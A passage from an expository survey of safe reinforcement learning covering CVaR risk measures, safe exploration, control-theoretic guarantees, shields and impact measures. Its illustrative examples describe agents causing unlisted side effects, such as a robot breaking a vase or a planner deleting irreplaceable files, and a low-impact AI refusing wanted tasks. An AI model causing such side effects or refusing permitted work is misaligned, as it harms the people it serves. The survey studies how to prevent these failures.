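| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 4 | 9 | Stairs |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 4 | 1 | Corridor |

Calling a robot "risk-averse" therefore does not determine which route it will take. The designer still has to decide whether frequent small disappointments are worse than a rare fall, and set $\alpha$ or $\beta$ accordingly. A small $\alpha$ also requires a lot of data, because with $\alpha = 0.01$ only ten of every thousand runs count towards the estimate. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) addresses this shortage by fitting a statistical model of extreme values to the tail.

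### From bad luck to a wrong model

A risk measure guards against bad luck in a world whose probabilities the agent knows. CVaR also guards against some errors in those probabilities. It can also be defined as the lowest average return that an adversary could produce by changing them. The adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it can raise the probability of a fall on the stairs tenfold, from 5% to 50%, which lowers the average return to 1, the CVaR in the table.

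Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the result to whole runs. Their adversary multiplies the probability of the transition at step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$, subject to

$$\delta_1 \delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

for every possible run. The worst expected total under this limit is exactly the CVaR of the total. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can make one transition ten times as likely or two successive transitions about 3.2 times as likely each, but it can't arrange for the worst to happen at every step. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore also prepares for a model that is wrong by a limited amount.

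This protection covers only events that the model allows. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. If the robot's model contains no wet floors, CVaR does not prepare the robot for them.

Chow and colleagues tested robustness on a grid of 3,312 squares with 80 obstacles, where 5% of moves went astray. They computed one policy to minimise the average cost and another to minimise the CVaR of the cost with $\alpha = 0.11$. Then they moved each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability 0.5 and ran both policies 400 times, on 20 altered maps. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse policy 5 times, though the risk-averse policy's successful runs cost only about 4% more on average. The theorem does not cover this error, because a moved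 obstacle can cause a collision where the model allowed none. The risk-averse policy presumably failed less often because the room it left for stray moves also left room for mistakes in the map.

Their planning algorithm in effect lets the agent choose its actions after seeing how the adversary has divided its budget, but an agent has to commit to a policy before the adversary acts. Hau and colleagues constructed an MDP in which this flaw makes the computed value too high and the resulting policy suboptimal, however finely the algorithm divides the range of risk levels. The link between CVaR and model errors still holds, since it concerns a policy that is already fixed. Other planners avoid the problem by adding the rewards earned so far to the state. The agent needs this information because only returns below $z$ reduce its CVaR, so a robot that is already safely above $z$ can take a gamble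 that would be reckless for one below it.

### Risk limits in recent experiments

Risk measures can also replace the average in a constraint. *BCPPO* (2026) reports that 18 of 175 trained policies, across five tasks, kept their mean cost within the budget while the CVaR of their cost exceeded it. Most combinations of method and task showed no such gap.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared the two kinds of limit on CarGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task. One set of agents had to keep the average cost under 25, and the other had to keep the expected excess over 25 close to zero, so that episodes below 25 could not offset episodes above it. They trained some agents for this budget alone and others to handle a range of budgets. Each row of the table covers five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

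| Training | Limit applies to | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of budgets | Average | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Range of budgets | Excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| One budget | Average | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| One budget | Excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

All four kinds of agent met the usual benchmark of a mean cost below 25, but those with a limit on average cost exceeded 25 in about a third of their episodes. Limiting the excess made such episodes much rarer. It reduced return by 2% for agents trained on a range of budgets and by 18% for those trained on a single budget, so the 2% loss should not be treated as typical.

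Caution can also slow a robot down. In *DiffCVaR* (2026), robots had to navigate among more obstacles than they had met in training. A learned policy with a CVaR safety condition succeeded on 88.2% of runs, against 42.4% for plain RL, but its runs took nearly three times as long. Another controller based on CVaR succeeded on only 40.4%, so using CVaR does not by itself make a controller robust.

### Harm that never reaches the return

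All of these methods start from a return or cost that somebody has defined, and they differ in how they weigh its possible values. Two policies with the same distribution of returns get the same score at every $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whatever else they do to the world.

In the grid with the vase, the direct route earns 0.81 and the detour earns 0.66. Since chance plays no part, each route's mean, certainty equivalent, worst case and CVaR all equal its return. Even the most cautious robot therefore takes the direct route and breaks the vase, as the risk-neutral one does. Planning against an adversary does not help, because the adversary chooses events that lower the return, and a broken vase does not lower it.

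Risk aversion can even cause a robot to break the vase. Suppose the detour earned 0.85 on average but only 0.5 in the worst case. A risk-neutral robot would take the detour and spare the vase, while a worst-case robot would break the vase for a guaranteed 0.81. Risk aversion would protect the vase only by coincidence, for instance if the shards might puncture a tyre and delay the robot.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) makes the same objection to safe RL in general, arguing that its agents can converge to arbitrarily undesirable policies when the objective is misspecified. The objection also applies to a criterion built for safety. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) rewrites the aim of never entering an unsafe state as an exponential criterion, whose value measures how slowly the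 chance of having stayed safe decays over a long run, but the designer must first specify which states are safe.

Risk aversion can protect against a harm that the stated reward omits if the agent is uncertain about the reward function. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes a 2017 method that treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one and acts cautiously where the evidence is ambiguous, with promising results on toy problems. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the true reward subtracts 1 for breaking the vase. The direct route returns 0.81 or −0.19, with a mean of 0.71, so a risk-neutral robot prefers it to the detour's 0.66. A robot that maximises CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$ compares −0.19 with 0.66 and takes the detour, but only because one of its candidate reward functions already penalises breaking the vase.

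## How can an agent explore without doing damage?

The cautious robot in the last example compared both routes before it moved. A learning agent often can't, because it finds out what its actions do by trying them. Exploration can therefore cause damage even when the reward function is right. Even if the designer remembers to subtract 1 for breaking the vase, a robot that learns only from experience has to break a vase before the penalty changes its behaviour.

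An agent can still do damage after it has learned about the penalty. Many algorithms choose a random action some of the time so that the agent keeps discovering alternatives. If the robot does this on 10% of its steps and can move in four directions, it has a 2.5% chance of randomly moving into the vase on each step that it starts beside it. Over 100 such steps, the chance that it breaks the vase is 92%. Other algorithms add a bonus to the reward for trying anything unfamiliar, which draws the agent towards the actions whose results it can least predict.

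In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) traced the problem to the assumption, behind most theories of exploration, that the MDP is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. Every mistake can then eventually be put right, so an algorithm can safely favour whatever the agent has tried least. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot take off again after a crash, so the theoretical guarantees no longer apply.

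Every method of safe exploration needs some knowledge in advance. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the world behaves. The main methods differ in what the designer has to supply and in how much protection that provides.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies that keep a way home open. Imagine that an operator recalls a robot at time $T$. Until then the robot follows an outbound policy, and afterwards it follows a return policy. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is some return policy for which

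$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim b}\big[\Pr\nolimits_P(\text{the robot reaches } s_0 \text{ at or after time } T)\big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state and $b$ is the robot's belief, a probability distribution over the world's possible transition probabilities $P$. The designer chooses the safety level $\delta$ and supplies the initial belief. If that belief is sound, the robot can get home with probability at least $\delta$ whenever it is recalled.

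Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They instead used a stricter condition a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm replaces the many possible worlds with one average world and subtracts a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. It first solves an ordinary MDP to find the best way to return from each state. Then it solves a constrained MDP to find the policy that explores the most while keeping the estimated chance of return above $\delta$.

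### A one-way door

Suppose a robot has to map a small grid. It starts in a hall next to a store room whose door locks behind anyone who enters. The store room is unexplored, so it carries a large bonus. The operator will recall the robot after it goes in. The table shows the robot's chance of getting back to the hall under four beliefs about the store room, and the lower figure that the algorithm uses.

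| What the robot believes about the store room | Chance of return | Algorithm's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It has an exit that certainly works | 1 | 1 |
| It has an exit that is unlocked with probability 0.8 and otherwise locked for good | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| It has two exits, one to the hall and one to a sealed cellar, and either could be the right one | 0.5 | 0 |
| It has no exit | 0 | 0 |

If the first push on the doubtful exit fails, all later pushes will fail too. An average world would be misleading here, because each push in it has a fresh 80% chance of opening the door, so a robot that kept pushing would be sure to get out eventually. The algorithm corrects for this by subtracting $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ for each attempt. Its estimate $v$ then satisfies $v = 0.8 - 0.32 + 0.2v$, which gives 0.6. The estimated chance of failure is 0.4, twice the true figure, and Moldovan and Abbeel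 found the same factor of two in their grid worlds. At $\delta = 0.7$, the algorithm keeps the robot out even though the exact criterion would let it in.

With the two exits, a way back certainly exists, but the robot does not know which exit to take. The criterion requires one return policy for all the possible worlds, so it gives 0.5 rather than 1.

The robot can improve its chances by gathering information first. If a window in the hall shows the far side of the store room, the robot can look through it at no risk. If it sees an open exit, the door becomes safe to use at any $\delta$.

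If the hall contains a vase and the state records whether the vase is whole, as in the first grid, a robot that breaks it can never return to its home state. The criterion therefore forbids breaking the vase, even though nobody listed that as a harm. It also stops a cook from cracking an egg and keeps the robot out of a store room with no exit, even if its task lies inside, because the criterion doesn't depend on how much damage an irreversible step does. If the state records only the robot's position, the criterion allows the robot to break the vase, because the robot can still return home. The criterion also permits harm that the robot could undo but never does, such as parking in front of a fire exit, because it requires only that the robot be able to return.

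Moldovan and Abbeel tested their algorithm on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it couldn't climb out of. Over 15,000 steps, a rover without a safety constraint reduced the uncertainty of its map, measured as entropy, by 3,214 before it got stuck in a crater. With the safety level $\delta$ at 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, the reductions were 7,680, 12,660 and 35,975. Caution improved exploration because a stuck rover can't continue mapping, although the least cautious of the three safety levels did best. A constraint based on the average world alone, without the penalty, did as badly as no constraint. At a safety level of 0.98, planning took about 5.9 seconds per step, compared with 1.6 for the unconstrained rover.

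### Learning how to undo

A robot in a complicated environment may have no usable belief about its chances of return. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had the agent learn them. Their agent has a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which earns reward for restoring the starting conditions. Before the agent carries out an action proposed by the forward policy, it checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If

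$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min},$$

the agent abandons the attempt and the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability of a successful reset, apart from discounting, so $Q_{\min}$ does the job of $\delta$. The allowed region expands as the agent gets better at resetting.

The designer needs only a reward for being back at the start and a way to recognise that state, not a model of the world. However, the method gives no guarantee. A neural network's Q-values can be badly wrong in states the agent has never visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained up to 50 networks and compared their estimates. With a single network, the agent failed to learn one of the tasks and still needed many manual resets. Even with good estimates, an agent can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after visiting it or a similar one.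 The robot in the building with the one-way door would have to lock itself in at least once and wait for someone to let it out.

In a small grid with inescapable squares, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulation where a robot arm pushed a puck, the agent learned more slowly than ordinary RL but eventually matched its performance with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary RL and earned more reward. Fewer resets meant less damage during learning, but none of the agents avoided damage entirely.

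### Safe sets that grow

If nearby states are similarly safe, an agent can avoid making the first mistake by using measurements from safe states to estimate the safety of states it has not visited. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm based on this idea. Each state has an unknown safety value $r(s)$, such as how far the ground's slope is below a safe limit, and the agent must stay in states where $r(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$.

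A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that turns a few noisy measurements into an estimate $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state, including unvisited ones. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance. SafeMDP uses them to calculate a cautious lower bound,

$$\ell(s) = \mu(s) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more caution. It also assumes that the safety value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A new state $s$ counts as safe if there is a state $s'$ in the current safe set with

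$$\ell(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

If the lower bound on the safety value at the agent's position is 3 above the threshold, and the value can fall by at most 1 per metre, every square within 3 metres is safe.

A square that passes this test could still be a trap, so the agent must also be able to reach it and return to the earlier safe set through safe squares alone. SafeMDP would therefore reject a store room with no exit, even if its floor were harmless. Among the squares that could enlarge the safe set, the agent visits the one it is most uncertain about, takes a measurement and recalculates.

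SafeMDP needs a safe starting set, known and deterministic movements, a sensor for the safety value and correct assumptions about how smoothly that value varies. Turchetta and colleagues proved that under these conditions, with a probability chosen in advance, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy. Deterministic movement matters because it lets the algorithm label individual states as safe. Suppose the robot had a one in ten chance of getting trapped each time it crossed a stretch of floor. It would have a 0.81 chance of staying free after two crossings and a 0.73 chance after three, so at a required level of 0.8 the third crossing is unsafe while the first two are not. Moldovan and Abbeel concluded from a similar example that safety is a property of policies, not of states.

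Turchetta and colleagues also used Mars data, covering an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. Their rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. A rover that did not account for the need to return soon got stuck, and one that moved at random eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. But the theorem did not cover this run, because the researchers tuned the smoothness settings and fixed $\beta$ at 2, which put the lower bound only about 1.4 standard deviations below the estimate. Like Moldovan and Abbeel, they aimed for safety in each round separately, because a guarantee for the whole run would have made the rover too cautious. Over a long run, safety in each round is a much weaker standard. If each of 100 rounds independently had a 98% chance of being safe, the whole run would have only a 13% chance of being safe.

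### Guarantees from control theory

Control engineers usually have equations of motion, which let them calculate danger before it arrives. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), the state $x$ changes according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x,u,d),$$

where $u$ is the control and $d$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that stays within known limits. The designer specifies the acceptable states with a function $l(x)$ that is negative wherever the system has failed. Reachability analysis treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbance and computes the safety margin

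$$m(x) = \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ l(x_t),$$

in which the disturbance may respond to the control. The margin is the lowest value of $l$ that the system will ever reach if both sides play perfectly. States with $m(x) \ge 0$ form the largest set in which the controller can always prevent failure. A learning algorithm may do anything while $m(x) > 0$, and a precomputed safe action takes over when the margin reaches zero.

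For a robot driving towards a wall, let $l$ be the distance $y$ to the wall. At speed $v$ and with a braking deceleration of $a$, the robot needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so $m = y - v^2/2a$. At 4 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it must start braking 4 metres from the wall. If a wet floor could reduce the deceleration to 1.5, it must start 5.3 metres away. If the floor is slipperier than the designer allowed for and the deceleration is only 1.2, the robot will still start braking at 5.3 metres and will hit the wall at about 1.8 metres per second.

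Lyapunov functions and barrier functions can establish safety without solving the whole game. A Lyapunov function $W$ is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and under the chosen policy $\pi$ it always falls:

$$\nabla W(x) \cdot f(x,\pi(x)) < 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ other than the target.}$$

A system that starts with $W(x) \le c$ can therefore never leave the region where $W \le c$. If a robot always reduces its distance to a charging dock and starts 3 metres away, it will never be more than 3 metres away. This suits tasks with a resting point, but most exploration has none. A barrier function $B$ requires only that the system stay within the set where $B(x) \ge 0$. In every state of that set, some control must satisfy

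$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha B(x)$$

for a positive constant $\alpha$. Thus $B$ may fall quickly far from the boundary but must not fall at all on it. If a robot can set its speed directly and $B$ is its distance to the wall, the condition becomes $v \le \alpha y$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may approach at 4 metres per second from 4 metres away and at 1 metre per second from 1 metre away.

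To account for disturbances, the designer can require both conditions to hold for every disturbance within the limits. The designer has to find a function that satisfies them, and a poor choice makes the safe region needlessly small. Reachability analysis computes the largest safe region but requires much more computation. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points, and one with ten needs $10^{20}$. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) write in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that researchers could previously update such calculations during learning only for systems of about two dimensions. By splitting the problem into parts and reusing earlier results, they made updates at least ten times faster and handled a simulated ten-dimensional quadcopter.

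Fisac and colleagues tested reachability on a real quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path near the ground. It learned without crashing, although the safety calculation treated the aircraft as a point mass. Then they switched on a fan, which produced a stronger disturbance than the model allowed. A safety controller that relied on the model without checking it could let the quadrotor hit the ground. Their full system used a Gaussian process to compare the model's predictions with the actual motion, detected the mismatch and kept the aircraft out of the affected region. The safety guarantee still depends on the assumed limits on the disturbance, but this check makes a wrong assumption less dangerous.

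### Shields

A shield applies a similar worst-case calculation to systems with a finite number of states. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, start from safety rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. The designer also supplies a simplified model, called an abstraction, that includes everything the environment might do. A computer then solves a game between the agent and the environment to find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can obey the rules forever. The shield blocks an action if the environment's response could take the system out of this region.

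Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres can therefore flow in before an open valve can be closed, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Similarly, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before a closed valve can be reopened, so the shield opens it when the level falls to about 4 litres. The complete game has 602 states, and a desktop computer produced the shield in under a second.

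A shield can limit the agent to safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe action after it chooses. The second method works even with a finished policy that can't be retrained. But if the agent receives the ordinary reward after a correction during training, the reward doesn't discourage it from proposing unsafe actions, so the shield must remain in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields enforce the rules as long as the abstraction covers the environment's real behaviour, and that they block only actions that could lead to a violation under that abstraction. In a simulated driving task, a car with a shield never hit a wall and learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. Computing that shield took 2 seconds because the abstraction left out irrelevant detail and included only which walls were within 60 pixels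 of the car. Somebody still has to decide what the abstraction should include, as with a cost function.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that produces the formal model of a small grid world with a single command, so users do not have to write or read it. The tool computes the shield once, before training. One test grid has slippery floors beside lava. Risk there is measured as the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and users can set stricter or looser thresholds. The tool can automate the modeling because the grid world's rules already exist as software, whereas someone would still have to build the model for a robot in a house.

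Vignola and colleagues addressed the case where the agent doesn't know the equations of motion. Their algorithm draws many candidate models from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below the budget, with some margin, in every one of them. If the algorithm draws enough candidates, at least one is probably close to the truth. If each candidate has probability $p$ of being close enough, the probability that none of $M$ candidates is close enough is $(1-p)^M$. Since a candidate has to be close in every state variable at once, $p$ shrinks rapidly with the number of variables. With a 1% chance for each of four variables, 95% confidence would take about 300 million candidates. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their formal bound can be large and report that far fewer candidates were enough in practice.

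The algorithm also encourages exploration differently. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a bonus for uncertainty, which Vignola and colleagues consider hard to tune. They instead require each policy to visit a minimum amount of uncertain territory. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the agent follows it.

They tried a version of the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, choosing its controls 60 times per second. The car started with a policy learned from recorded drives. In three training runs, it improved on that policy and kept its collision cost within the limit throughout, while a version that used an average estimate had higher costs. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the proof of safety does not cover the car, because it used a group of neural networks instead of the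 Gaussian process. Even where the proof applies, it limits only the expected cost of each episode. The method also assumes that someone returns the car to the start after every attempt, which is work that Eysenbach and colleagues had aimed to reduce nine years earlier.

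## How do impact measures penalise harms that nobody listed?

Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion kept the robot from breaking the vase in the hall, although nobody had listed the vase, because the robot could never undo the damage. It would also have kept a cook from cracking an egg, no matter how much reward the omelette earned. Impact measures try to prevent harms like the broken vase while still allowing useful changes like the cracked egg. The designer multiplies the measured impact by a weight and subtracts the result, called an impact penalty, from the reward, so the agent can still make a change if the task's reward outweighs the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as an AI that achieves something while doing as little else as possible.

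### From forbidden changes to a penalty

An early attempt came from research on planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, imagined a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they proposed a condition called dont-disturb. Let $W_0$ describe the world when the agent receives its command, and let $W_j$ describe it after the agent's $j$-th action. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every instance of $C$,

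$$\text{whenever } C \text{ is true in } W_0, \text{ it is also true in } W_1, W_2, \dots, W_n.$$

A weaker condition, restore($C$), applies only to the final state $W_n$, and only if the goal does not require $C$ to be false. An agent under dont-disturb must refuse a command it cannot carry out safely, whereas an agent under restore gives the command priority and then tidies up as well as it can. The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. If deleting a file would violate a condition, the planner can back up the file first or look for another action.

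One condition can protect many objects. If $C$ stands for "$x$ is whole", dont-disturb protects every vase and window in the building, without requiring the robot to repair a vase that was already broken. But the designer still has to think of that condition. A designer could instead protect every fact about the world, but then the agent could do nothing. Weld and Etzioni gave the example of an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs, and asked "How many?" They suggested an agent that uses as few as possible, but noted that finding the plan that uses the fewest might mean examining every plan. They also assumed that only the agent changes the world. Planning researchers have since returned to the problem, for example in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues.

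A penalty answers the question about eggs by giving each change a price. Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explored this idea in *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagined sending an AI's source code down a wire where a random event occasionally erases it. The AI's impact is then the difference between the predicted future in which the code arrives and the one in which it doesn't. In his example, the AI makes paperclips and gets no credit for any beyond the first thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed the proposal and gave the AI the objective

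$$U = u - \beta I,$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $I$ is the impact and $\beta$ is the weight. They too put an upper limit on $u$, so that the AI could not justify an enormous impact with an enormous gain.

Defining $I$ is difficult because every action moves some atoms, and the differences multiply over time. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore described the world by a very large number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $v$ is one possible combination of their values, a simple measure is

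$$I = \max_v \big|P(v \mid \text{AI on}) - P(v \mid \text{AI off})\big|.$$

An impact measure that compares probabilities doesn't count chaotic effects that the AI can't predict. For example, if turning on the AI will probably change where next year's hurricane strikes, but the AI can't predict how, then its estimate of the probability that the hurricane hits any given coast is the same whether the AI is on or off. The measured impact is therefore zero.

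Taking the maximum can understate a large change, however. Suppose that 500,000 combinations are equally likely with the AI off, and 500,000 entirely different ones are equally likely with it on. Everything has changed, but $I$ is only 1/500,000. Armstrong and Levinstein mentioned softer versions of the maximum and several other measures. One of these uses a large set of utility functions, each of which scores how good a future is by a different standard, and measures how much turning the AI on changes each function's expected value. AUP, described below, works similarly.

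To set the weight $\beta$, a designer could start with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a million small reductions might be harmless and the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. A low-impact AI would also refuse some tasks that people want done, such as saving the earth from an asteroid. For the asteroid, they proposed two AIs, one to calculate a laser's horizontal aim and the other its vertical aim. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so a correct answer has little impact.

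### Compared with what?

Armstrong and Levinstein left their measures abstract. Krakovna and colleagues put the idea in a form that an RL agent could use, giving the agent at every step the reward

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state the agent compares with the actual state $s_{t+1}$, and the deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between them. The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately.

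The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the run began. The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since then. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would exist if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing for one step.

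Suppose a block of ice melts by itself over ten minutes, and a robot breaks a vase in minute 2. The table shows the comparison at minute 10.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | What the robot pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Ice frozen, vase whole | The ice and the vase, at every step after each changes |
| Inaction | Ice melted, vase whole | The vase, at every step after it breaks |
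| Stepwise inaction | Ice melted, vase broken | The vase, once, in minute 2 |

The starting-state baseline penalises the robot for the ice, which can give it a reason to interfere with events that have nothing to do with its task. The inaction baseline removes this penalty, but it can give the robot a reason to undo its own useful work to return to the baseline. The stepwise baseline penalises each action only once, when the robot takes it, so the robot gains nothing by undoing it later. According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline also rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to be in a good state. The starting-state baseline fits a world that people have already arranged well, the inaction baseline fits one that processes already under way will arrange well, and the stepwise baseline allows for people who keep rearranging the world in response to the agent.

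The right weight $\beta$ also depends on the baseline. In the earlier grid, the direct route through the vase takes three steps and earns about 0.15 more than the detour. Suppose only the change to the vase counts, with deviation $d$. The stepwise baseline applies the penalty $\beta d$ once, so $\beta d$ has to exceed 0.15 for the robot to take the detour. The other two baselines apply it at all three steps, for a discounted total of $2.71\beta d$, so a $\beta d$ of 0.06 is enough.

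"Doing nothing" can mean different things. Armstrong and Levinstein took it to mean that nobody had ever switched the AI on, while later researchers usually take it to mean that the agent performs a no-op, an action that does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that these definitions differ because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. A robot standing idle in a doorway still blocks it, and only the first definition counts the blockage as impact.

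### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. Suppose a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. When the robot lets go, the vase is whole in the actual state and the baseline. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing in the previous step, so it is broken in the baseline too and the robot is never penalised.

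Krakovna and colleagues handle this with inaction rollouts. After each action, the agent uses a model of its environment to simulate two futures in which it takes only no-ops, one starting from the actual state and the other from the baseline. The vase breaks in the first future but not in the second, so the robot is penalised as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every step and gave the step $k$ moves ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first two steps, when the vase is still whole in both futures, have weights of 0.1 and 0.09. The later steps have a total weight of 0.81, so the penalty is 81% of what it would be for breaking the vase immediately.

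### One vase or a hundred

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. With $\gamma_r = 1$, it is the highest probability of ever arriving, so only irreversible changes count. With $\gamma_r < 1$, reversible changes also cost something, because getting back takes time. The unreachability measure is then

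$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

This turns the "keep a way back" rule of safe exploration into a penalty, so an agent can still take an irreversible step if its task requires one. But the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. A robot receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step therefore has no reason to avoid further damage.

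Relative reachability looks at every state the agent could have reached, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

The maximum with 0 means that a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues worked through an example with two vases and four states: both whole, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. At each step the robot can break a vase or do nothing. If it breaks vase 1, it can no longer reach the two states in which vase 1 is whole. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the relative reachability penalty is therefore $2/4 = 0.5$. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the baseline's reachability was 1 for the state with both vases whole and 0.9 for the state with only vase 2 broken, which is one step away, so the penalty is $(1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475$.

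| Actual state, compared with both vases whole | Unreachability | Relative reachability, $\gamma_r = 1$ | Relative reachability, $\gamma_r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase 1 broken | 1 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Both broken | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Relative reachability only partly solves the problem of the hundred vases. With $n$ vases there are $2^n$ states, and a robot that has broken $k$ of them can reach $2^{n-k}$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalty is therefore $1 - 2^{-k}$. It is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.999 for ten and just under 1 for a hundred, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more than others, perhaps based on human feedback.

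### Attainable utility preservation

People care about more than which states an agent can reach. Turner and colleagues therefore measured how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, expressed as auxiliary reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_n$. They reasoned that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and damaging factory equipment interferes with making anything the equipment could produce. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may thus preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even if it is not in the set. In their experiments, they usually drew 30 functions at random, each giving every state a reward between 0 and 1.

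If $Q_i$ is the Q-function for $r_i$ and $\varnothing$ is the no-op, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The stepwise baseline is built into this formula, which compares each action with doing nothing for one step. Since a designer could multiply all the auxiliary rewards by 100 without changing the goals they express, attainable utility preservation (AUP) divides the penalty by a scale:

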